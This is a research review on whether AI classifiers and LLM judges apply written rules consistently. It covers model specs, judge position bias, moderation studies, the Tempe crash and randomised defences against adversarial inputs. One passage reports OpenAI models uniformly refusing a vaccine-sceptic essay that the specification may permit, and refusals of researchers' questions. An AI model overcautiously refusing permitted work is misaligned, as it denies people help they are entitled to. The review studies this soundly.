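Courts have the same problem with statutes, and lawyers have developed canons of interpretation to limit it. He et al. turned 12 interpretive strategies from law into instructions for the model judges. A judge using the "narrow" strategy follows the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores their purpose, while one using the "broad" strategy considers what the rule's author wanted to achieve. Under "negative implication", a judge treats anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. Without any instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, though most read a few of the rules narrowly.

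The table shows the average entropy among the five judges when they received no strategy, and when they all received the strategy that produced the least or the most disagreement.

| Rule, shortened | No strategy | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
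| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Prescribing a strategy usually helped, but no strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication produced the least disagreement on the equality and human-control rules and the most on the rule about assumptions. Someone therefore has to choose a strategy for each rule, and entropy is a poor guide to that choice. Entropy would be zero whether all five judges read the equality rule literally and failed the pancake recipe or read the rule for its purpose and passed the recipe.

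Testing a single model can also hide the problem. He and colleagues had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, apply the equality rule under different strategies. Its answers hardly changed, making the rule the most stable of the 56 by this measure. A developer who had tested only that model would have thought the equality rule was the clearest in the set, even though it was the most disputed.

### Rewriting the rules

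The other remedy is to change the text of the rules. He and colleagues had a small language model rewrite five rules so that different strategies would lead to the same judgement. One method showed the model three disputed conversations, collected ten drafts per round and kept the one with the lowest entropy. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 80% on agreement and 20% on staying close to the original wording.

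The best rewrites nearly eliminated disagreement on the 5,000 test conversations. For a rule against torture, slavery and cruelty, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. For the other four rules, it fell from 0.317–0.413 to 0.016–0.096. This disagreement was among the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, under the 12 strategies, so the result does not show that different models would agree on the new wording. With the original wording, the five models had already reached consensus on more than three quarters of the conversations for two of these rules.

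A rewrite can also increase agreement between judges by changing what the rule requires. The original torture rule requires a reply to "discourage and oppose" such treatment, while the new one forbids the reply to "promote or condone" it. The pancake recipe fails the original rule if it is read literally, but passes the new one on any reading. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites thought that this one kept the original meaning. A majority thought so for only one in five of the drafts from the first method. One of those drafts turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, but checking for one doesn't test whether the reply minimises those risks.

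### Searching for gaps in a specification

AI companies also write specifications, long documents that set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for requests that these documents do not settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and, for each pair, had language models write a user request that forces a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Adding versions in which the user already favours one of the values brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

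Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer on two values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the 12 scores on one value, using whichever value gives the larger figure. For example, six scores of 1 and six of 4 give 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. In a subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

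Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, with Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voting on whether each answer complied. None of the five answers complied for 0.7% of the requests that had produced the least disagreement and 9.7% of those that had produced the most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on some requests every answer breaks some principle, which would explain why more varied answers were not more likely to include an acceptable one. If a dangerous-sounding question could come from a researcher, for example, refusing it violates the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering it violates a safety principle. Some requests may also simply be hard for every model, which would raise both disagreement and failure. Because the requests were designed to force conflicts, these percentages are a poor guide to failure rates in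 ordinary use.

The three judges often disagreed about compliance too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 67.5% to 76.8% of 5,000 answers, with an average of 72.2%. The judges objected to about 40% of the answers, so agreement by chance would be 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (72.2 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42, well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached with detailed guidelines. How the researchers settle split votes also matters, because the 9.7% becomes 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer.

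Most of the disagreements that the researchers examined came from different readings of the specification rather than oversights. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories is itself inaccurate. Claude was the more lenient judge of an explanation of how banks assess loans, which it accepted as educational, while o3 objected that the explanation lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

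### Principles that conflict or do not apply

A standard with several principles can leave a case open in two ways, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, define precisely. They consider an annotator, human or model, who must pick the better of two replies under a list of principles. There are three possible situations:

- consensus, when at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other;
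- conflict, when two principles favour different replies;
- indifference, when no principle favours either.

The annotator has legitimate discretion under conflict, and under indifference the principles offer no guidance at all.

Suppose the two principles for the line task are "go by orientation" and "go by brightness", and the choice is between the two labels. Image A, the vertical line on the dark background, is a conflict. A uniform grey square with every pixel at 0.2 is a case of indifference, because its pixels add up to 5 and its rows and columns are alike. The zigzag is a tie by orientation but "vertical" by brightness, so it counts as a consensus. A consensus in this sense can therefore rest on one principle that has no sensible bearing on the case.

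Buyl and colleagues applied the scheme to two collections of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies, HH from Anthropic and PKU from Peking University. They asked GPT-4o which reply each principle favoured, using the 21 seed principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. Where there was a consensus, they measured arbitrariness, the share of an annotator's choices that went against it.

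| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Three models trained to predict human choices | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o seems almost perfectly principled because it was compared with itself, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Using GPT-4o as the standard also affects the human figures. A person who went against the "consensus" may have read a principle differently from GPT-4o, or followed one that was not on the list, since neither collection came with a full list of the principles behind it. Calling the 28.9% "arbitrary" is therefore too strong, and the figure is better evidence that GPT-4o reads the principles differently from people.

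Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, takes these results as support for the idea from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, that even a perfectly clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter and how much weight it has against other principles. Where the principles do not settle a label, it depends on the instructions to annotators, the tie-breaking rule or the way votes are combined. The finished labels do not show where this happened, so a dataset can appear to follow its principles when other choices determined many of the labels. Razeghi doubts that a longer list of rules would solve this problem, and asks developers to record why one principle prevailed over another so that others can review the decision.

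This argument is convincing for principles like "avoid harm" but much less so for rules like the full-line rule, which a program can apply without judgement once someone has defined a bright pixel. For rules between these extremes, adding detail reduces the need for interpretation, as it did for Röttger and colleagues' annotators, but some cases still require judgement.

### What settles a close call

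When the rules leave two options nearly equal, the order in which a model reads them can determine which one it chooses. Suppose a model is judging two answers, A and B. Let d be how much better it rates A than B, apart from any effect of order, and let b be a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first. With A first, the judge prefers A if d + b is positive. With B first, it prefers A if d − b is positive. Swapping the order changes the verdict only when d lies between −b and b. In that range, the judge picks the first answer, or the second if b is negative, as if it were following an unwritten tie-breaking rule.

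In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small models judge 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 32% and 50% of the verdicts. Repeating 100 of the pairs in the same order changed none, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. The models' first verdicts matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time when the swap left the verdict unchanged, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when it didn't.

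More accurate judges depend less on order. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B but only 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax M2 series. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B. The preference for one position can be very strong. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

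Less evidence supports the claim that order matters mainly in close calls. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the effect is strongest when the two answers are of similar quality. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found that verdicts on pairs of scientific papers were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that could declare a tie did so every time they compared two identical plain answers. Order mattered only when one of the answers displayed something like citations. A fixed bonus for position cannot explain this result either. A judge may therefore handle exact ties well and still be swayed by order when the answers look different but are hard to rank.

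Multiple-choice questions resemble classification more closely, because the model picks from a fixed list. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took thousands of exam questions and put the correct option first in every question, then second, third and fourth. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

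| Model | English, immediate answer | English, reasoning first | Chinese, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected, but GPT-5.2's result in Chinese shows that a model that performs well in English may not do so in other languages. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on a law school admission test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The changes corrected mistakes about as often as they introduced them, which suggests that the models' answers were unstable rather than biased toward a particular position.

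The same effect may occur in classifiers that read a policy, since a policy has to list its labels in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), rearranging a scoring guide changed which answer ranked highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. For pairwise judging, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the common remedy of running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. This replaces the hidden rule with an explicit one but doubles the number of comparisons to run. The remaining verdicts can still be wrong, as the 60% to 69% in Shaik and colleagues' experiment shows.

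### Policies applied to borderline posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test on real posts of classifiers that apply a written policy. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 random posts and 1,000 unflagged posts that resembled ones Bluesky had flagged. Two researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. They gave the models Bluesky's policy in varying detail, from label definitions alone to a full version with 177 rules. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules in the full version from a company that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

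Detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe random posts, compared with 12% for Bluesky's own system, and 55% of the posts Gemini flagged were unsafe. These figures are based on only 27 unsafe posts. Gemini would have found about 18 of them and flagged about 15 safe posts by mistake. Among the posts that had escaped flagging, it found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 80% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Giving the models earlier decisions as examples instead of the policy worked about equally well on random posts but was slower and more expensive.

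Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models which rules they had relied on. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, and 40% of the rules were cited by neither. The rules they cited were more similar when they gave a post the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58). On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Both models had the whole policy, so they differed over which part governed the case. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its label, but the pattern fits the conflicts between principles that Buyl and colleagues describe.

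Some models barely respond to the policy they are given. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on random posts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the two kinds of error. The general model it was built from scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested image classifiers under five policies, from very permissive to very restrictive, and found that performance still depended heavily on the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group. WildGuard, a moderation model, consistently flagged the reclaimed examples as harmful because it responded to the word and ignored how it was used.

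Two methods leave less of the decision to the model. One is to give borderline content its own label. The instructions in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use "Controversial" for requests that contain nothing explicitly prohibited but whose intent or context could be misread. This label identifies doubtful cases, but it creates two vague boundaries where there was one. The other method is to separate the facts from the rules. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image classifiers, votes establish each picture's attributes, and explicit rules convert those attributes into a label. If someone disputes a label, reviewers can then check whether the cause was an attribute or a rule.

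### Whether agreement shows a correct reading

If several models read a policy the same way, that could be because the reading is right or because the models share a bias. Votes from several judges are strong evidence only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and they mostly do not. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge repeatedly, with some randomness, and measured the correlation ρ between its errors. For Qwen3 models it was about 0.95 on one dataset. By a standard statistical formula, n votes with correlation ρ are worth about

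n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so five votes were worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04. Accordingly, going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Yang and colleagues found that even panels of judges from several model families did worse than independent judges would have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the panel, because majority voting diluted its verdicts with weaker, redundant ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges also overrate less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

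These studies mostly used tasks with reference answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to the question of interpretation because its judges applied written scoring criteria. It found that language models and another kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unwritten conventions that human raters know, and disagreement among the raters, but the data could not distinguish among them. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the judges may have read the criteria correctly, and the criteria need changing.

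Zhang and colleagues found a case in which every OpenAI model may have departed from the specification by refusing to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals fit the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy, but the document also includes an instruction to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and a similar example in which the model should comply. The models' agreement doesn't show which passage takes priority, because they may all have learned the same behavior in training.

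Disagreement between judges is therefore more informative than agreement, because if there is only one intended reading, at least one judge must have departed from it. To find out whether a unanimous reading is correct, a developer needs rulings from the people who wrote the policy, especially on cases where a narrow and a broad reading give opposite answers. For the equality rule, one of the first questions to ask them is whether a pancake recipe complies.

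## Does consistency make a classifier safer?

The safety argument for consistency has five premises:

1. Classifiers in use meet ambiguous inputs.
2. Accuracy on clear inputs does not reveal how a classifier settles ambiguous ones.
3. Attackers, search programs and ordinary change can make ambiguous inputs common.
4. Unstable or unknown answers to such inputs cause harm or prevent a proper audit.
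5. A stated standard, consistently followed, reduces these problems.

The last premise has the thinnest evidence behind it.

### Whether a classifier has to judge ambiguous inputs

The best count of disputed cases in ordinary use comes from online moderation. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments in 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers moderate with the help of bots. Of these decisions, 13.5% involved cases on which two moderators had taken opposite actions.

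That figure is only a rough guide to ambiguity. Some disputes arose because a bot applied a crude keyword filter, and the communities, which had volunteered their logs, were mostly political or controversial. The logs also end in November 2022. But even a tenth of that rate would mean more than 50,000 disputed decisions in these 24 communities alone.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that deliberately excludes ambiguous images. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers look for any image that the classifier confidently gets wrong. An image counts only if at least three people check it and all of them agree that it definitely shows one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object must fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys and drawings do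 not count.

The organisers had good reasons for these restrictions. Earlier contests allowed attackers to make only small changes to a labelled image, and assumed that the label still applied. In this contest attackers may submit anything, so only people can supply the right answer. That answer has to be beyond dispute because a single confident mistake eliminates a classifier. Brown and colleagues add that avoiding all confident mistakes may be possible only on unambiguous tasks.

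Excluding ambiguous images also makes a perfect score possible in principle. A gradual blend from a bird to a bicycle must cross the classifier's decision boundary somewhere, but it also passes through images that the judges would reject as ambiguous. The boundary can fall among those images without lowering the score. A classifier could therefore label every clear image correctly and still have no consistent way of handling ambiguous ones.

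This does limit the safety argument, but it applies to a contest whose judges throw out ambiguous images. A contestant's classifier could confidently label random noise "bird" without penalty, while a system in use might act on that label. Such a system can abstain, ask for another photograph or take an action that is safe under either label. The judges also need a standard for deciding which images are ambiguous. For example, their instructions exclude stuffed birds, and a review board hears appeals.

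Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks, followed by the full contest once defenders could reliably beat those attacks. The first classifier to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. Their paper reports no winner, so although it is a useful guide to posing the problem, it doesn't show that anyone can solve it.

### What a good test score leaves open

Two classifiers that agree on every training image can disagree on every ambiguous one, as the brightness and orientation rules do. A larger test does not help much if ambiguous inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is ambiguous and an auditor checks 300 inputs at random. The chance that the sample contains no ambiguous input is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If the auditor finds no mistakes, the overall error rate is probably below 1%, but the classifier could still mislabel every ambiguous input.

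Rare inputs can also become common because someone selects for them. Suppose a spam filter stops 99% of clear spam but only half of borderline messages. If a sender starts with 990 clear and 10 borderline messages, about 10 clear and 5 borderline ones get through, so borderline messages go from 1% of those sent to a third of those that get through. Without knowing how the filter works, the sender can then write another 1,000 messages in the same proportions as those that got through, and about 96% of the messages that get through this time will be borderline.

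A search program has the same effect even when nobody intends harm. If it searches for the black-and-white 5×5 image that the brightness rule scores highest, it finds an all-white square, which contains no line.

Both the inputs and the classifier change over time. Online language shifts, so a word on a list of slurs may turn up in a harmless joke. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the same model's moderation of a single topic varied over time. Models from the same company also differed in which topics they refused most often. For GPT-4.1 it was US political figures, and for GPT-5 it was abortion. An audit of one version may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

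### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually detailed record of how a classifier's changing labels can contribute to a death.

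The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The label affected the object's predicted path in two ways. First, it supplied a typical goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Second, whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, and so lost the evidence that the object was crossing the road.

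| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
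| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. It was about 50 metres away at that point and needed about 42 metres to stop, given the software's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27.

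The labels were all wrong as well as inconsistent. When "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for the software to use some history, it predicted movement along the left lane, not across the road. A consistent "bicycle" label from the start might have led to the same wrong prediction. A consistent "pedestrian" label would have helped more, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, although it did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

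The crash is therefore strong evidence that unstable labels are dangerous when later steps depend on them, but much weaker evidence that stability alone is enough for safety. The input was also not ambiguous in the strict sense, since the NTSB treats "pedestrian" as the correct label. Abstaining makes a system safer only if what the system does next is safe. The "other" label worked much like abstention, but the software then predicted that the unknown object would not move.

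The NTSB did not name the labels as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The Board listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's group had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators badly and did too little about the tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system;
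- the pedestrian, whom drugs had impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk;
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee such tests sufficiently.

Two design decisions also removed protection. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it would not brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. The company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

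After the crash, Uber's group changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. This made the predicted path depend less on the labels, but did not make the labels more consistent. In a simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also labelled the woman correctly and allowed for people crossing mid-block, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

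### Arbitrary decisions about online posts

Moderation errors are rarely fatal, but they affect far more people and are easier to study. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained a language model 40 times to recognise toxic posts, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. On 34% of the test posts, at least two versions gave different labels. For 16 versions of a second model, the figure was 24%.

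Comparing such decisions to a judge flipping a coin, as Gomez and colleagues do, overstates the problem. On average, two versions of the first model labeled only 8.3% of posts differently. When the full set of versions split on a post, typically about 86% gave one label and 14% the other. The 34% figure would also rise if the team trained more versions, because a post counts if even one version labels it differently from the rest. Still, whether some people's posts stay up would depend on a random seed.

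The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to restrict expression only by law and only where necessary. Gomez and colleagues argue that a removal decided by a random seed violates this principle, even when the removal happens to be correct, because a seed is not a rule. They acknowledge that the treaty binds states and not companies. Whether or not the treaty applies, they point out, an auditor cannot tell if another seed would have reversed a decision without comparing several models.

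For the first model, 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of posts attacking women or men. The versions disagreed more often on posts that human annotators had also disagreed on. But they also disagreed on many posts that annotators had labeled unanimously, so a better standard for ambiguous posts would remove only part of the arbitrariness.

More agreement would not have made these models accurate. On one deliberately difficult set of posts, the published model was right only 58% of the time, while pairs of retrained versions disagreed on 8.4% of the posts. If all the versions were equally accurate, any two would both be wrong on about 38% of the posts (the 42% error rate minus half of the 8.4%), so making them agree everywhere would leave most of the errors in place.

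These models were small, and they learned their standard from labelled examples. Newer moderation systems can be given a standard in their instructions, so researchers can test more directly whether stating one helps. *Policy Over Purpose* gave models 300 posts containing slurs, some used with hostility and some reclaimed by the groups they target, with and without definitions of the two uses. The definitions brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the judgement of people from those groups, but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further from it.

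ShieldGemma, a moderation model, improved most at identifying reclaimed uses, from 0.45 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did so mainly by becoming more lenient. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones, which makes it more likely to miss real abuse. All of these models are now old, and 300 posts is a small test, but the results show that a clearly stated standard can also make a model's decisions worse.

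Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of each model's labels stayed the same when they varied the detail of Bluesky's policy. They also found that detailed rules roughly halved the number of random posts flagged. These findings are compatible because the models flagged few random posts to begin with. A detailed policy may therefore change few labels overall but still matter a great deal for the few borderline posts.

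The clearest benefit of a written standard is that people can change it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, the systems that read their policy in the prompt responded to new definitions, for better or worse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not, because their policies are built in. Their criteria were also the hardest to inspect, so faults in them would be harder to explain and correct.

### What consistency gives

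The benefits of consistency do not all depend on the same property, and each of them can coexist with bad decisions.

| Benefit | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict the label | a known rule and the same answer every time | the predictable answer is a bad one |
| An audit applies to later cases | a model that stays the same, and a test that includes ambiguous inputs | the auditor checks the model against a bad standard |
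| Similar cases get equal treatment | a standard that identifies the relevant similarities | everyone gets equally bad treatment |
| One correction fixes many cases | a change that reaches every case of the same kind | nobody notices the fault |

Measuring a classifier's consistency doesn't show whether its standard is good. For example, a government could require a classifier to remove all criticism of its leaders. If the classifier followed this standard perfectly, the censorship would be easier to prove but also more thorough.

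### When a consistent rule is wrong

Keyword filters are very consistent but often wrong. Alipour and colleagues describe a Reddit comment about people who were "too entrenched in education". A bot removed it under a ban on transgender topics because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". The bot would remove any other comment containing that word. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the person approved what the bot had removed.

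Consistent errors can be worse than random ones. Suppose a classifier labels an object three times, with an independent 10% chance of error each time. Taking the majority label reduces the error rate to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If the classifier instead always mislabels the same tenth of objects, the error rate stays at 10% however many times it classifies each one.

This is a serious objection to valuing stability for its own sake, but a system benefits from varied answers only if it combines them. The software in the Tempe crash dropped an object's history after each new label instead of combining the labels. Consistent errors also have the advantage that people can find and remove them. The bot had recorded the matching letters as its reason for removing the comment, so a moderator could see the mistake and rewrite the filter, which would fix every later case as well. This helps only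 if someone checks the results.

### Gaming a published rule

If people know exactly how a classifier decides, they can adapt to it. Suppose a platform has two spam filters that each miss a different disguise. If the platform always uses the first filter, a spammer who knows this will use the disguise it misses and succeed every time. If the platform picks a filter at random for each message, either disguise works only half the time.

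Several results support random choice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that, in their model of attack and defence, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that performs better. Under a strong attack on small colour photographs, their randomised method was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for a standard defence. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a better label. In that setting, a random mixture of rules makes fewer errors than the best single rule only under certain conditions, which the paper tries to identify.

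*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) compares picking one classifier from a group at random for each input with averaging the scores of the whole group. With random choice, the group is never easier to attack than its weakest member. The attacker has to choose one altered image before the draw, so the chance of success is an average over the members, which cannexceed the chance against the weakest one. Averaging the scores does not guarantee this, and the paper constructs a case in which the averaged classifier is easier to attack than either of its two members.

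Random choice is much less effective against someone who can try again. In the spam example, the chance that at least one of n messages gets through is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which reaches 97% after five attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that randomness can make a defence less secure than a deterministic version of it. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible when attackers know the details of the system. They also found that making a defence deterministic simplifies testing and does not weaken an effective defence.

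Brown and colleagues show how randomness can mislead testers. They added random noise to each image and reported only the winning label, not the scores. This stopped two of their three warm-up attacks, although the underlying classifier was no better. One attack followed the decision boundary, which the noise kept moving. The other relied on small changes in the scores, which the testers could no longer see. A team that tested only against those two attacks would have overestimated its defence.

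Developers can sometimes keep the benefit of randomness and still get repeatable answers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that draws a fixed set of random numbers in advance, runs the classifier with each one, and returns the majority label, so the same input always gets the same answer. With enough draws, the new classifier will very probably be about as hard to attack as the random one. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker, so squaring the number of options only doubles the number of draws.

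These results all concern inputs that have a correct label. If a standard accepts either label for a zigzag, someone who draws zigzags to get the label they prefer has not defeated the standard. Gaming does harm when people can change the feature a rule depends on without changing what the label is meant to describe. Anyone who learned the brightness rule could turn a "vertical" into a "horizontal" by darkening the image slightly. Random choice would make that trick less reliable, but a rule based on orientation would make it useless. A company can also publish its standard and some settled examples without publishing the model that applies them.

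### One rule for everyone

A rule can treat people equally within one organisation and still do great damage if every organisation uses it. Gomez and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic leviathan" from König and from Creel and Hellman for algorithms that have too much control over people's freedoms and access to resources. If every platform used the same model, a writer whose posts the model misread could not escape the error by switching platforms.

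The problem is clearest when places are scarce. Suppose five colleges each have 40 places left and the same 80 equally qualified applicants. If all five break the tie alphabetically, the same 40 people get five offers each and the other 40 get none. If each college holds its own lottery, an applicant's chance of getting no offer is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The colleges make 200 offers in both cases, but the lotteries leave only two or three people without an offer on average.

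This is a good argument against one kind of uniformity, and a stated standard can accommodate it. A college can announce that it will choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery, publish the method and keep a record of the draw. It treats these applicants alike by giving them the same chance. Inspectors can check that the college followed the procedure, which they can't do if the variation comes from an unrecorded random seed.

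Lotteries suit moderation less well, because keeping one acceptable post online does not use up a place that another post needs. Variety between platforms can still give people a second chance. However, *Policy Over Purpose* found that systems differed greatly in whether they recognised reclaimed slurs, and that being designed for moderation did not explain the differences. A platform's choice of supplier could therefore decide whether a post stays up, even if the written policy is the same. It seems better for platforms to differ because they have chosen different standards than because their suppliers' models apply the same standard differently.

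### Rules and judgement

A rigid rule ignores context that a person would notice, which seems to matter more for trolling than for formatting violations in the Reddit logs. Violations of formatting rules, such as a limit on comment length, made up about 11% of the undisputed cases, and moderators rarely disagreed about them. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases but 5% of the undisputed ones. Whether a remark is trolling depends on its author's intent, which a keyword or a character count cannot establish.

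Much of the apparent superiority of human judgement in these logs comes from people correcting poor filters. Alipour and colleagues measured how much a comment's text helped a trained model predict the final decision. Cases in which people had overruled bots were easier to predict than undisputed human decisions, so many of them needed no special insight. Cases in which people had overruled other people were harder. The best language model in the test, Llama 70B, scored about 0.51 on these, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. A score of 0.51 is close to what guessing achieves when both outcomes are equally common. Stronger models now exist and may do better, but the test also treats the last moderator's decision as correct, and that decision may have been wrong.

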